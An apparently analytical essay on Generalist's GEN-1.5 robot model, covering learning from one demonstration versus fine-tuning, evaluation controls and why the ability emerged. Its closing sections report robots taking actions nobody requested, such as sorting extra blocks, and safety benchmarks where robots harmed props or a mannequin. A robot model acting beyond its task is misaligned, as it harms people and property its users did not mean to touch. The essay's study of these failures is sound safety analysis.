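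A fair comparison would fill in the top two rows. For each task, the team would give both methods the same demonstration. One method would place it in the context window, and the other would take gradient steps on it. The robot would attempt the task from the same set of starting positions under both methods. Repeating the test with two and four demonstrations would show whether extra examples help one method more than the other. Short tasks would work best, because four demonstrations of 3 seconds leave 18 seconds of live memory, while four of 6 seconds leave only 6. The team would also have to try several numbers of gradient steps, since the best number for 50 demonstrations may be far too many for one.

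The cases in which prompting beat one to five steps come closest to this comparison. If "the same demonstration data" means a single demonstration, prompting did better with the same information. If it means the whole five minutes, prompting did better with much less data. But without the margins, it is hard to tell how many of these wins were luck.

Extra demonstrations in the window might help GEN-1.5 a lot or only a little. Huang and colleagues report that in LMAct, which tests general-purpose models on games and simulated control, increasing the number of expert episodes from zero to as many as 512 often helped little. They note that when extra examples don't help, the model may have learned all it could from the first few, may barely use examples, or may understand the task but lack the control to carry it out. By contrast, Instant Policy did much better on new objects with four demonstrations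 than with one.

Measuring how much either method helps also requires the pretrained model's success rate with no prompt and no extra training, which Generalist has not published. If that model already succeeded 40% of the time on the ten tasks, one demonstration would have added 19 percentage points and ten gradient steps would have added 43. If it succeeded 5% of the time, the gains would be 54 and 78 points.

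### What the robot would do without the demonstration

People in the pretraining recordings probably opened most of the jars they picked up, so a model that predicts what a person would do next might start twisting the lid of a closed jar without any prompt. It might also guess the task from a zipped pouch, or from a brush lying next to a cube and a bowl. Some other tasks are much harder to guess, since a person could do many things with a phone on a table, and turning it upside down is not an obvious one.

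Robot researchers have found this problem with spoken or written instructions too. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. Huang and colleagues report that a policy can do well on it when given only a number identifying the task, because the scene reveals what the task is. A variant called LIBERO-CF keeps the familiar scenes but asks for a different task that is also possible in them. The VLAs tested on it often did the task they associated with the scene instead.

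An NVIDIA experiment shows how large the effect can be on a real robot. Researchers placed two fruits on a table and told the robot which one to put on a plate. An older model, GR00T N1, chose the right fruit 46.6% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. Its successor, GR00T N1.5, chose correctly 93.3% of the time. Overall success rose from 43.3% to 83.0%.

Both models consistently put some fruit on the plate. If NVIDIA had used only one fruit, the older model would have looked nearly as good as the newer one, even though it made little or no use of the instruction. Dividing each model's success rate by how often it chose the right fruit suggests that, after choosing correctly, the older model succeeded about 93% of the time and the newer one about 89%. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from following the instruction.

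Most of Generalist's ten tasks, as described, are closer to the one-fruit version. To find out how much of the 59% is due to the demonstrations, the company could run each task in three conditions, with the same weights and the same starting scenes:

- **The right demonstration:** the robot receives a recording of someone twisting off a lid.
- **No demonstration:** the window contains only the live scene, which measures what the robot does out of habit.
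- **A different demonstration:** the robot receives a recording of another task that is possible in the same scene, such as laying the jar on its side.

Huang and colleagues recommend all three. Suppose the robot opens the jar 60% of the time with the right demonstration. The demonstration adds only 10 percentage points if the robot opens the jar 50% of the time without one, but 55 if it does so 5% of the time. Twenty rollouts per condition would be enough to tell 60% from 5%, but not from 50%.

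A version of this test exists for navigation. The NOLO system watches a video of a building, then tries to find its way around the building in simulation. Huang and colleagues report that it reached its goal 43.65% of the time with the video and 33.58% without it, so about three-quarters of its success did not depend on the video.

Testing the robot without a demonstration could mislead if it were the only control. A robot with only a motionless scene in its window might stay still, because long pauses in the recordings often continue. Almost any clip of moving hands might then start it moving, and it would do whatever the scene suggested. It would fail without a demonstration and succeed with the right one, despite learning nothing about the task from it. A demonstration of a different action would expose this, because the robot would still open the jar after watching someone lay it on its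 side.

The evaluators would have to record what the robot tried to do separately from whether it managed to do it. A single success rate would count the same failure for a robot that probably understood the demonstration but knocked the jar off the table while reaching for its side, and for one that ignored the demonstration and unscrewed the lid with good control. RoboFollow, another benchmark that Huang and colleagues describe, scores intention and execution separately in scenes that allow several tasks.

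Huang and colleagues also suggest changing the demonstration in ways that should not matter. The robot should still open the jar if a different person twists off the lid in the recording, or if the jar is on the other side of the table. A model that passes both kinds of test is responding to the task in the recording, while one that changes its behaviour with every new recording may be responding to incidental details. Any written instruction has to stay the same across the tests, since a change in the text could also explain a change in the robot's behaviour.

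The demonstrations probably have a substantial effect. The pretrained model was the same for all ten tasks, and a robot seems unlikely to flip a phone or fold a sheet of paper so often without being shown. But that argument is much weaker for the jar and the pouch, and the published average combines all ten tasks.

Good results on these controls would show that the demonstration determines which task the robot attempts, but not that the task was new to the model. Huang and colleagues note that it stays uncertain whether a task is new as long as a developer doesn't disclose its pretraining data.

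### What a 59% success rate is good for

For repeated work, the differences between the published rates are larger than they look.

| Method | Average success rate | Failures in 100 attempts | Chance of ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5, one demonstration | 59% | 41 | 0.5% |
| GEN-1.5, ten gradient steps | 83% | 17 | 16% |
| GEN-1, full post-training on other tasks | 99% | 1 | 90% |

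Generalist described GEN-1's 99% success rate as production-level, according to The Robot Report. Neither GEN-1.5 result is close to that, and GeekPark says 59% is not high enough for deployment.

Letting the robot try again makes it more likely to complete a task, but someone has to notice each failure and put the objects back. Three tries at 59% would give a 93% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent, but often they are not. A robot that has misinterpreted the demonstration will probably do so again, and a cup that has rolled off the table may be broken.

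Whether the ten-step method is worthwhile depends on how often the task comes up, because a person first has to record about 50 demonstrations. If there are only ten jars to open, it would be quicker to open them by hand. With a physical prompt, the person opens one jar and the robot needs about 15 attempts to open the other nine, assuming each failed attempt leaves the jar intact. For a thousand jars, the 50 demonstrations would soon be worth the effort.

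Huang and colleagues propose measuring changeover time, the time from receiving a new task to doing it at a required quality. It includes recording, training, testing and resetting the objects, and they consider repeatable performance a better endpoint than a first success. By this measure, prompting is extremely fast if one supervised success is enough, but on the published averages, prompting alone doesn't reach a 99% success rate.

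Prompting gives an early indication of which tasks are worth training, although it doesn't give that training a head start, because fine-tuning begins from the same pretrained weights whether or not anyone has prompted the model. An engineer could record one demonstration of each of 20 candidate tasks in an afternoon and let the robot try each task ten times. Ten attempts would usually separate a task the robot can nearly do from one it can't do at all, though they are too few to separate a 50% success rate from 60%. The engineer could then decide which tasks should get five minutes of training data and which should get the hour that Generalist used for each of GEN-1's 99% results.

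## Why the ability appeared without being trained for

Generalist did not set out to build a robot that learns from one demonstration and did not expect physical prompts to work at all. The company calls the ability emergent and says its cause is hard to pinpoint.

### What "emergent" means here

Generalist trained GEN-1.5 to predict the next action in continuous stretches of activity, drawn at random from the company's recordings. No part of the training was designed specifically to teach the model to learn from examples. Generalist did not change the architecture to encourage this, use a meta-learning loop like MAML's, or add a second training objective.

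Huang and colleagues contrast this with training on pairs of recordings of the same task, the method Duan and colleagues used. In simplified notation, paired training reduces the error

Σ_t ℓ(a_t; D, h_t)

where D is one recording, h_t and a_t are the history and the next action in the other, and ℓ is the prediction error. GEN-1.5's training corresponds to

Σ_t ℓ(a_t; h_t)

where h_t is up to 30 seconds of a single recording. Nothing marks any part of h_t as an example.

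This training still rewarded the model for using its context, because the last 30 seconds contain many clues about the next action, such as which object the person has just picked up. Unexpectedly, the model can also use a clip from another time and place.

Researchers sometimes use "emergent" for an ability that appears suddenly as models grow. Generalist has not published evidence of a sudden jump, because it gives no success rates for prompting at earlier stages of pretraining. Huang and colleagues caution that all-or-nothing scores can make gradual progress look abrupt. For example, if a task takes three movements and the robot's success rate on each one rises from 40% to 84%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 6% to 59%.

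Generalist offers two tentative explanations, both based on research into language models. One concerns how often actions occur and how they cluster in time, and the other the repetitive cycles of physical work.

### Rare actions that come in bursts

Data is bursty if an item tends to appear several times close together and then not at all for a long while. In a large set of recordings, threading a bead might be one action in 100,000, but a person who threads one bead usually threads many. If actions occurred independently, a 30-second stretch with one threaded bead would almost never contain another.

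Data is Zipfian if a few items are very common and a great many are rare, according to the formula

p(x) ∝ 1 / x^α

where x is an item's rank, with 1 for the most common, and α determines how unequal the frequencies are. With 1,000 kinds of action and α = 1, the ten most common would account for 39% of all actions. The 500 rarest would together account for 9%, and each of them for less than 0.03%.

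A model can store common actions in its weights because it trains on them often. It has little chance to memorise a rare action, but if the action also occurred 15 seconds earlier, the model can lower its error by using that occurrence as a guide.

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested which properties of the data make a network learn from context. The network was a transformer, the type behind most language models, and the data were images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight images with their labels, followed by one image that the network had to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the label or look for the same character earlier in the sequence. In sequences called "bursty", the character to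 be labelled appeared three times among the eight labelled images.

To test in-context learning, the researchers gave the network four examples each of two characters it had never trained on, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Memorized labels could not help, and guessing would be right half the time. To test memory, they used characters from training that did not appear earlier in the sequence.

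In-context learning improved as the share of bursty sequences rose, and as the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800. Both burstiness and a large number of characters were necessary. In-context learning also became stronger when a character could have several labels, as long as its label stayed the same within a sequence. Jars in Generalist's recordings are similar, since a person might open, wash or put away a jar, but is likely to do the same thing to several in a row.

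Zipfian data let the network combine in-context learning with memory, but did not cause in-context learning in this experiment. When all characters were equally common, the network learned from context but memorised almost nothing. As the frequencies became more unequal, in-context learning got worse and memory for the most common characters improved. At α = 1, roughly the value for natural languages, the network did well at both. GEN-1.5 needs both abilities, because it has to take the task from the demonstration and the movements from its weights.

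Two other results bear on GEN-1.5. Recurrent networks, an older type that compresses the past into a running summary, never beat chance on the in-context test, so the right data alone was not enough. Generalist does not name GEN-1.5's architecture in its post. In the networks that did learn in context, the ability tended to weaken later in training as they memorised more. Further pretraining might not keep improving GEN-1.5's response to prompts, even if its prediction error continues to fall.

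Labelling a character is much simpler than controlling two arms, but there is some evidence from robots that variety matters. Huang and colleagues describe Behavior Prompting Policy, a robot model trained to follow demonstrations. With the total fixed at 10,000 drawing demonstrations, the model did better when they covered more drawings with fewer examples of each. Its average error was 9.5 pixels with 500 drawings, 5.1 with 1,000 and 3.4 with 2,000. However, this model was trained specifically to use demonstrations, so the result does not establish that variety would produce the ability by itself.

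Chan and colleagues suggested in 2022 that developers outside language might be missing out on in-context learning because they often balance their datasets so that every category is equally common. Generalist's recordings of people doing ordinary work do not seem to have been balanced this way, since the company does not mention it. But Generalist says only that its data "may" be bursty and Zipfian, and has not published measurements of either property.

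### Work that repeats in cycles

Generalist's other hypothesis is that the model learned to detect and continue repeated patterns. Suppose a person stacks six cups, and that half of all people stack every cup upright and the other half stack every cup upside down. A model that ignores the earlier cups guesses each time and is right for three of the six on average, while a model that uses them guesses only for the first cup and is right for 5.5 on average. Training to predict the next action therefore rewards using the earlier cups, even though nobody designed the recording as a lesson.

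A physical prompt resembles one completed cycle followed by the start of the next. The demonstration ends with a cup on the stack, and the live scene has another cup to stack. The lengths also match, since a 30-second stretch of pretraining data can hold several cycles of 3 to 12 seconds.

Generalist cites *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023), a study that two of Generalist's founders, Florence and Zeng, worked on at Google DeepMind. The researchers wrote sine waves as series of whole numbers and had language models continue them. Several models did so almost perfectly, especially when given more periods of the wave.

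They then tested the models on robot movements. A person guided a robot's arm through a sweeping motion for 20 to 30 seconds, and the models received the first two-thirds of the recorded positions and predicted the rest. Larger models generally made smaller errors. In another test, a model given two loops drawn on a whiteboard could produce a third. None of the models had additional training for these tests.

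Continuing a sweep is easier than following a physical prompt because the robot does not have to adapt the motion to objects in new places. Some of the number puzzles are more like following a physical prompt, because the model has to find the change in the examples and apply it to a new input. For example, if "5 3 0" becomes "3 5" and "7 6 1" becomes "6 7", then "4 8 5" should become "8 4". On a harder set of 800 visual puzzles written as text, the best model solved 85. When Mirchandani and colleagues replaced the digits with random symbols, it still solved about 44 on average, so about half of its success did not depend on familiar symbols.

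These experiments are good evidence that a network trained to predict sequences can continue patterns in a kind of data it was not trained on. They are weaker evidence for Generalist's hypothesis about the cause, because Mirchandani and colleagues used language models that were already trained and did not vary how repetitive the training text was.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The two hypotheses overlap, since a repeated cycle is also a burst. They differ when an action recurs after an interruption. For example, if a cook opens a jar with a rubber grip, stirs a pot, and then opens another jar with the grip, the actions are bursty but don't form a cycle.

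If repetition is the main cause, prompts should work best for tasks that people often do many times in a row, such as stacking cups. The robot should also tend to repeat a task after finishing it, so if it opened one jar, it might open a second one that someone put in front of it. If rare actions that come in bursts are the main cause, the prompt should matter most for unusual actions, and the robot should do common ones largely from its weights.

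A direct test would be to pretrain copies of the model on different selections of the recordings, each with the same number of hours, and compare how well the copies follow demonstrations.

| Pretraining data | If rare bursts are the cause | If cycles are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recordings | Prompts work | Prompts work |
| No back-to-back cycles, but rare actions still recur within 30 seconds | Prompts work | Prompts work poorly |
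| Many cycles, but only of a few common actions | Prompts work poorly | Prompts work |
| No action recurs within 30 seconds | Prompts work poorly | Prompts work poorly |

The selections would also differ in other ways. For example, removing cycles would remove most packing and sorting, so the researchers would need to test tasks that are equally common in every selection. They would also need to include attempts without a demonstration, to distinguish worse use of prompts from worse control of the arms.

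Repeating GEN-1.5's eight months of pretraining four times would be very expensive. Smaller models would be cheaper, but they might not learn from context at all, and then comparing them would be useless. Generalist could start with its existing model by measuring how often each kind of action recurs in the recordings, with and without interruptions, and checking which measure better predicts how much a prompt helps. This would be weaker evidence, because actions that people repeat often may also be easier.

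If prompts still worked after pretraining on data in which no action recurs, neither hypothesis would explain the ability. The model might instead have learned that people usually work toward one goal for a while. Someone who has taken out a jar of coffee and a spoon will probably scoop next, even though no scooping has happened yet. A model that infers a goal from the last 20 seconds might also infer one from a demonstration.

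### Learning a skill or recognising one

A robot that opens a jar after one demonstration may have learned how to open jars, or it may have known how already and learned only that someone wants the jar open. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), a paper on language models, describes earlier research that calls these task learning and task recognition. It also describes a theory in which a model treats the examples as evidence about a hidden task. For a robot, the theory could be written as

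p(a | D, h) = Σ_k p(k | D, h) p(a | k, h)

where each k is a task that the model can already attempt. The demonstration D changes how probable each task is, but not how the robot carries it out.

Suppose that when the robot faces a closed jar, the model assigns a 70% probability to opening it, 25% to moving it and 5% to laying it on its side. The user then demonstrates laying a jar on its side, and this demonstration is 100 times as likely under that task as under either of the other two. The probability of that task rises from 5% to 5 / (5 + 0.95), or 84%. The robot would now probably lay the jar on its side instead of opening it, without having learned a new skill. In this account, a demonstration could not help if the model had no way to lay a jar on its side.

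Language models can benefit from examples even when many of the answers are wrong. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples of tasks such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative, then replaced the correct answers with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points and usually stayed well above the level without examples.

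The models still used other information in the examples, including what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible, and the format of a text followed by an answer. When Min and colleagues removed that format, the examples helped little or not at all. They conclude that the models did not learn new tasks, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and answers from the examples. The models did learn in a broader sense, because the examples made their answers more accurate.

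*Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a general description of how language models use examples. It also reports a test in which a general-purpose model directed a robot policy already trained on the benchmark's tasks. The success rate rose from 92.6% to 96.5% when the model had access to a video of each task. The policy's weights did not change, so the video could only improve how the system used movements the policy could already make.

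But Min and colleagues' result has important limits. They tested only classification and multiple-choice questions, and some effects were much larger than the average. In one case, random answers lowered performance by nearly 14 points. They also mention later research in which reversing the answers did much more harm than randomising them. And the models had already learned what "positive" and "negative" mean, so they could do well without learning anything from the pairing.

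Chan and colleagues removed that shortcut by using new characters with random labels, and their network could still learn from context almost as well as it did with characters from its training data. They present this as evidence against the view that in-context learning only draws on examples from training.

Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced the process inside language models. The network stores each example's label together with the kind of input that came before it, then looks up the matching label when a new input arrives, so it does use the pairing of inputs and labels. Gao found the same components in models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Among these models, those that more strongly suppressed the labels' ordinary meanings also followed reversed labels more readily.

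The lookup in Gao's models depends on a signal indicating that some label has already repeated, which links it to the repetition hypothesis. But a single physical prompt normally shows a task only once, so GEN-1.5 may use another mechanism.

Recognition and learning can also happen together. Li and Campbell (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that language models represent the general type of task throughout the text. They form a more detailed representation only at certain points, and this one can transfer the task to another copy of the model. A robot model could similarly represent "opening something" throughout an attempt and use the details of the demonstrated twist only when its gripper reaches the lid.

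Generalist describes something closer to recognition. It compares a physical prompt, or one gradient step on a minute of data, to reminding the model of something it "nearly knows". Bare-hand prompts also suggest recognition, because when they work, the robot must get much of the movement from its weights.

Generalist could run a version of Min and colleagues' experiment by keeping the video in a physical prompt and replacing the recorded actions with actions from another clip. If the success rate barely fell, the robot would be using the clip mainly to identify the task. If it fell sharply, the recorded actions would matter too, although the mismatch between video and actions might itself cause the drop.

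A test of whether the robot learns from a demonstration needs a task whose answer pretraining could not have supplied. For example, a person could put a red, a blue and a yellow block into three cups, one in each. There are six ways to do this, and none is more sensible than another, so a robot that ignored the demonstration but still put one block in each cup would match it about one time in six. If the robot matched much more often, and changed its arrangement when the demonstration changed, it would be learning the arrangement from the demonstration.

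This would still be a simple kind of learning. Huang and colleagues distinguish between choosing a familiar task, combining familiar rules, and inferring an unfamiliar rule. Their example of an unfamiliar rule is sorting objects into slots by size when all rules of that kind were left out of training. None of the ten tasks in Generalist's test requires this kind of inference. The test also doesn't show whether a demonstration can teach the model a movement it has never made.

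### Whether the ten tasks were new

Generalist says it did not design the pretraining data to include the tasks and chose prompts without regard to what the data contained. The recordings could still include many similar activities. If people opened a jar only once every 100 hours, half a million hours would include about 5,000 examples.

The company's best published evidence on whether a task was new to the model comes from a different experiment, in which the company searched about 1.9 million pretraining scenes for activities similar to a block-sweeping task. The model learned that task through fine-tuning, and the company has not published a similar search for the ten tasks it taught by prompting.

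Skild AI, a competitor, released its own in-context learner, S1, in the same month. According to Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, other recent work of this kind, including GEN-1.5, mostly covers tasks that are short or already in the pretraining data. Generalist agrees that its tasks are short. Skild AI gives no evidence specific to GEN-1.5 for the claim about pretraining data, and such evidence would be hard to provide without access to Generalist's recordings.

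Skild AI itself points out that a task's length is separate from its novelty. A new kind of latch might take three seconds to open, while a ten-minute cleaning job could consist entirely of familiar movements. Generalist's tasks are short, which limits what the test shows about long jobs, but they could still be new to the model.

Skild AI does have evidence that familiarity with a task matters. It trained two versions of a model on the same data, one given a video demonstration and the other written instructions. With 1,000 hours of data, the version given written instructions did better on tasks from the training data, at 53% to 43%. With 100,000 hours, the version given a demonstration did better on tasks that Skild AI classed as unseen, at 66% to 9%. These are success rates per step, and people intervened after failures so that the robot could attempt the remaining steps.

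The results are another reason to treat success on a familiar task as weak evidence of learning from a demonstration, but they do not show which kind of task Generalist used. Skild AI's classification also relies on its own unpublished data, and outsiders can check neither that data nor Generalist's.

Generalist could start by searching the pretraining data for each of the ten tasks. The search should compare movements and images as well as written descriptions, because a person unzipping a tent moves much like a person unzipping a pencil pouch. Generalist could then train a smaller model without any recordings of zips and test whether it can still unzip the pouch from one demonstration. This would show whether the ability depends on having seen zips in pretraining, provided the smaller model could learn from prompts at all.

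Outsiders could also choose the tasks after Generalist had fixed the model's weights. They might make an object that exists nowhere else, such as a box that opens only when someone presses one side, slides the lid left and then lifts it. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping the objects and movements familiar and changing only the relation between them, so that poor control alone would not explain a failure. The box would require familiar movements in a new order.

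### Whether robot models need training to use demonstrations

The roboticist Chris Paxton, writing about GEN-1.5 and S1 in late August 2026, said that learning from a prompt does not seem to arise naturally in robot models the way it does in large language models. Developers often have to train robot models specifically to use an earlier video.

Most earlier work supports this. Fu and colleagues' model scored zero without specially recorded demonstrations. *ICLR* describes a policy whose training sequences join several recordings of one task, with the first few serving as demonstrations. Skild AI also included a demonstration in each of S1's training episodes.

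GEN-1.5 contradicts the strong version of this view, that developers always need special training, because it learned to use demonstrations without it. The weaker version, that they often need it, could still be true, since GEN-1.5 is only one model and has an unusually large dataset. Special training might also improve its 59% average.

The form of the data may explain why earlier models needed that help. Researchers usually record robot demonstrations as separate episodes, each running from the start of a task to its end. A model that trains on one episode at a time rarely has a completed example of the task in its context. Generalist's continuous recordings can include one completed cycle of a task and the start of the next. If either of Generalist's hypotheses is right, a model trained on the same recordings cut into separate tasks should be much worse at using demonstrations.

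Fu and colleagues' model did much worse when its training also counted errors on the actions inside the demonstration. This result is harder to reconcile with GEN-1.5, whose next-action training probably counts errors throughout each stretch. The difference could come from the amount of data, its variety, or the continuous recordings.

Training a model specifically to learn from examples can also have side effects. Min and colleagues tested one language model trained this way, and it lost less than one point when the answers in the examples were random. They suspect that the training encouraged it to rely on simpler features, such as the format. A robot model trained on paired demonstrations might similarly learn to identify the type of task and ignore how the person did it, especially if the training data shows only one way to do each type.

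Huang and colleagues propose varying the amount of pretraining and the use of paired demonstrations independently, while keeping the robot and the task information the same. For GEN-1.5, this could mean continuing to train one copy on ordinary recordings and another on paired ones for the same number of steps. If the copy trained on pairs followed demonstrations much better, paired training would still be worthwhile even though the ability can appear without it.

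## Actions beyond the demonstration and how to limit them

GEN-1.5 sometimes does things that nobody demonstrated, which Generalist calls improvisation. Prompted robots can improvise too, but the examples in this table all come from fine-tuned models.

| What the robot did | What the demonstrations showed | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Swept a block into a bowl with a banana | A person sweeping the block with a brush | 5 minutes of data, steps not published |
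| Lifted the block with a dustpan and tipped it into the bowl | A person sweeping the block with a brush | 5 minutes of data, steps not published |
| Swept the block with either hand | Sweeping with one hand only | 5 minutes of data, steps not published |
| Took a sheet of paper off the bowl before putting the block in, and sometimes put the paper back | A block going into an uncovered bowl | 5 minutes of data, 1 step |
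| Twisted the lids off unfamiliar cups and bottles | Twisting the lid off a jar | 5 minutes of data, 10 steps |
| Turned a jar lid with two hands | Turning the lid with one hand | Not published |
| Sorted blocks by colour or category | One block going into one bowl | Not published |

The robot used the banana in place of the brush, with much the same sweeping movement. Its use of the dustpan is more surprising, because it had to get the dustpan under the block, lift it and tip it, and it did so without written instructions. In another example, a Lego brick stuck to the robot's fingertips, and the robot pulled it off with its other hand.

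Most of these actions are new ways to reach the demonstrated result, but sorting the blocks and putting the paper back change the result itself. Generalist says that both happen "sometimes" but gives no rates.

### Whether the movements were new

An action can be missing from a task's demonstrations and still be common in the pretraining data. Barry told Automated about an early experiment in which the team had taught a robot to pick up a small bag with its left hand and shake it. In one rollout, the robot used its right hand. Zeng was sure that someone must have demonstrated this, but he watched every minute of the task's recordings and found no case of it. The movement was not necessarily new to the model, however, because it had already pretrained on people using both hands.

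Nobody can watch all of the pretraining data. GEN-1 turned a badly held washer around in mid-air with its other hand, and Barry believed the movement was not in the dataset but said he could no longer prove it.

For the sweeping task, Generalist used a nearest-neighbour language search over 1,891,392 pretraining scenes. The company doesn't explain the details. In the usual method, a network turns a written description of each scene into a list of numbers, or vector, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program then does the same for a query and returns the scenes with the highest similarity,

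s(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

where q is the query's vector and d is the scene's. Generalist reports that the closest scenes bore little resemblance to the task. To the best of its knowledge, the pretraining data contains no dustpan used in this way.

A search like this can only find actions included in the descriptions. If the scenes cover the whole dataset of more than half a million hours, they average at least about 16 minutes. A five-second scoop would take up around half a percent of a 16-minute scene and wouldn't appear in a label like "tidying the workshop". The search could also miss similar movements with unrelated descriptions, such as sliding a spatula under a pancake.

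The search results also depend on the query's wording, which Generalist doesn't give. A search for "sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush" would favour scenes with brushes and could rank a person scooping gravel with a dustpan far down the list.

The search could be tested on 100 scenes that are known to contain a scooping movement. If it found 90 of them, its failure to find a close match for the dustpan would be fairly strong evidence that none exists, but if it found only 20, the evidence would be weak. This would be a better check than having people watch a random sample of scenes. If they watched 300 and saw no scooping, up to 1% of all scenes, or about 19,000, could still plausibly contain it.

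The comparison with the task data matters most to someone using the robot, because the user demonstrated a brush and the robot did something else, even if pretraining contained thousands of scoops.

### Light teaching and unrequested behaviour

Generalist reports that GEN-1.5 improvises more often and in more sophisticated ways than GEN-1, and that this improvisation becomes stronger with fewer fine-tuning steps. The company says this is presumably because a lightly fine-tuned model stays closer to its pretrained state and can draw on a wider range of behaviours when something unexpected happens.

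Suppose a model is equally likely to stop after placing one block or to continue and sort the others. If each gradient step multiplied the odds of stopping by 1.5, the robot would continue in 40% of attempts after one step, but in less than 2% after ten.

Generalist gives no figures for this trend, and part of it could have another cause. A lightly adapted model probably makes more mistakes, so it needs to recover more often. Counting improvised actions only in attempts where nothing had gone wrong beforehand would separate the two causes.

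If the trend is real, it creates a problem, because a demonstration seldom shows what to avoid and the model fills that in from pretraining. The lightest forms of teaching change the pretrained behaviour least, so they should leave the most behaviour that nobody asked for.

The sorted blocks support the claim that demonstrations seldom show what to avoid. If each recording contained a single block, the recordings never showed a person leaving a second block alone, and gradient steps on them would do little to discourage sorting, however many there were. A recording could show this if there were five blocks on the table and the person placed one and withdrew. Predicting a reach for a second block would then be an error, which training would reduce. Generalist doesn't say whether its recordings included spare blocks. If they did, the model sorted the blocks despite evidence against it, which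 would be more worrying.

The moved paper is a harder case. The five minutes of data contained no paper, so the robot had not been shown whether to touch it. But the task implied removing it, because the robot could hardly put a block into a covered bowl otherwise, and most people would have done the same. Putting the paper back was a guess about what the user wanted. That would be right if the paper was keeping dust out of the bowl, but a nuisance if the user was about to add another block.

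The evidence that lighter teaching leaves more of this behaviour is weaker. The paper example is consistent with it, since that model had taken only one gradient step, but Generalist doesn't report results for the same covered bowl after ten steps or a thousand. The sorting example isn't evidence either way, because its step count is unknown.

The company could test this by putting several spare blocks and a covered bowl in front of the robot, running models with different amounts of fine-tuning, and counting how often the robot moves something the task doesn't require it to move. The test should also include a physical prompt, because a demonstration that stays in the context window might keep the robot closer to the task than a single gradient step does.

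Fast teaching also leaves less time to discover unwanted behaviour. Generalist hopes that anyone will be able to make a robot useful in seconds, but someone who teaches a task that quickly is unlikely to test it a hundred times before relying on it. If the robot did something unwanted in 2% of attempts, there would be about an 18% chance of seeing it in ten trial runs and about an 87% chance in a hundred.

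### Generalist on unwanted behaviour

When Generalist announced GEN-1 in April 2026, it discussed unplanned behaviour in a short passage on alignment, which means getting an AI system to behave as people intend. Its examples were shaking a bag to settle an object inside, reorganising misplaced items and reaching for falling objects. The company noted that these physical actions have real consequences. It wrote that success depends on the task, the workflow and the user, and that what a robot should not do is perhaps more important than what it must do. Unplanned behaviour could therefore be a strength or at times a liability, and the company aimed to get better at steering its models.

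Reorganising misplaced items is very similar to sorting blocks, which Generalist presented four months later as an intriguing example of GEN-1.5's abilities. The GEN-1.5 announcement describes no safety measures or safety tests. It also doesn't discuss liability again, although it reports more improvisation than before.

Barry told Automated in April that the team wanted to tell a model to do one thing and not another without deleting the whole dataset, and was still learning how. He said adding language makes the system very steerable, and that the company had done a little of this. With language, a user might write "leave the other blocks where they are". Generalist has not published a test of whether GEN-1.5 follows such a restriction.

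### Tests of whether robots avoid harm

Acting beyond the demonstration is harmless when the robot is sorting blocks, but it could be riskier with other objects. The published examples don't show what the robot would do if it could only push the block with a phone or a kitchen knife. Other groups have tested robot models in hazardous scenes, but they haven't tested GEN-1.5.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for unsafe behaviour without putting anyone at risk. They edited pictures of a robot's table to add a hazard, then ran a policy for eight seconds per attempt inside a video model that predicted what the robot's cameras would show next. They kept only scenes in which neither the picture alone nor the request alone revealed the danger.

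In a video model's simulation, a robot touched a human hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the lid. Choromanski and colleagues then recreated both scenes with real props, and the real robot did the same. They give no overall rate of unsafe behaviour, so the method shows that such failures exist but not how common they are. More than 1,600 trials on real robots confirmed that the video model could rank policies by how well they did ordinary tasks, but that ranking doesn't measure how often they behave unsafely.

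The laptop case shows a problem with limiting robots to what people have shown them. The safe action was to move the scissors first, which nobody had requested. A robot that clears a sheet of paper off a bowl might have done better.

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared how often a policy completes a harmful task and a harmless one that needs the same movements. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. For the real-world tests, they fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's π0 on safe demonstrations only and ran it on a robot arm. They tested five kinds of task, running each instruction 100 times and using a soft mannequin in place of a baby.

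Learning movements from harmless examples taught the robot almost nothing about when not to make them. It completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. Among tasks that involved handing something to the baby, it completed 89% of the safe ones and 82% of the unsafe ones.

Counting completed tasks can also make a clumsy robot look safe. In simulation, π0 completed 33% of the unsafe tasks but reached the point of imminent harm in 61%. Many of the failures came after that point, for instance when the robot dropped the object.

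In *HazardArena*, the instruction usually mentions the danger. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes many simulated scenes where only the image shows the danger, such as a request to close a microwave while a cat is in the door's path. The benchmark has 91 hazardous scenes and 12 safe ones that call for similar actions. None of the hazardous tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should not carry them out.

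Physical Intelligence's π0.5 caused harm in 19.0% of hazardous attempts, and in 34.6% after fine-tuning on demonstrations that contained no hazards. Neither version ever held still instead of acting. Chang and colleagues conclude that the VLAs they tested caused little harm mainly because they could rarely do the tasks.

More fine-tuning led to more harm here, which may seem to conflict with Generalist's results. The results probably differ because of what the models could do before fine-tuning. π0.5 was poor at the benchmark's tasks until it had trained on similar ones, so fine-tuning mostly added ability. GEN-1.5 can already do a good deal with one gradient step or none, so a user can't rely on a lack of skill to prevent harm.

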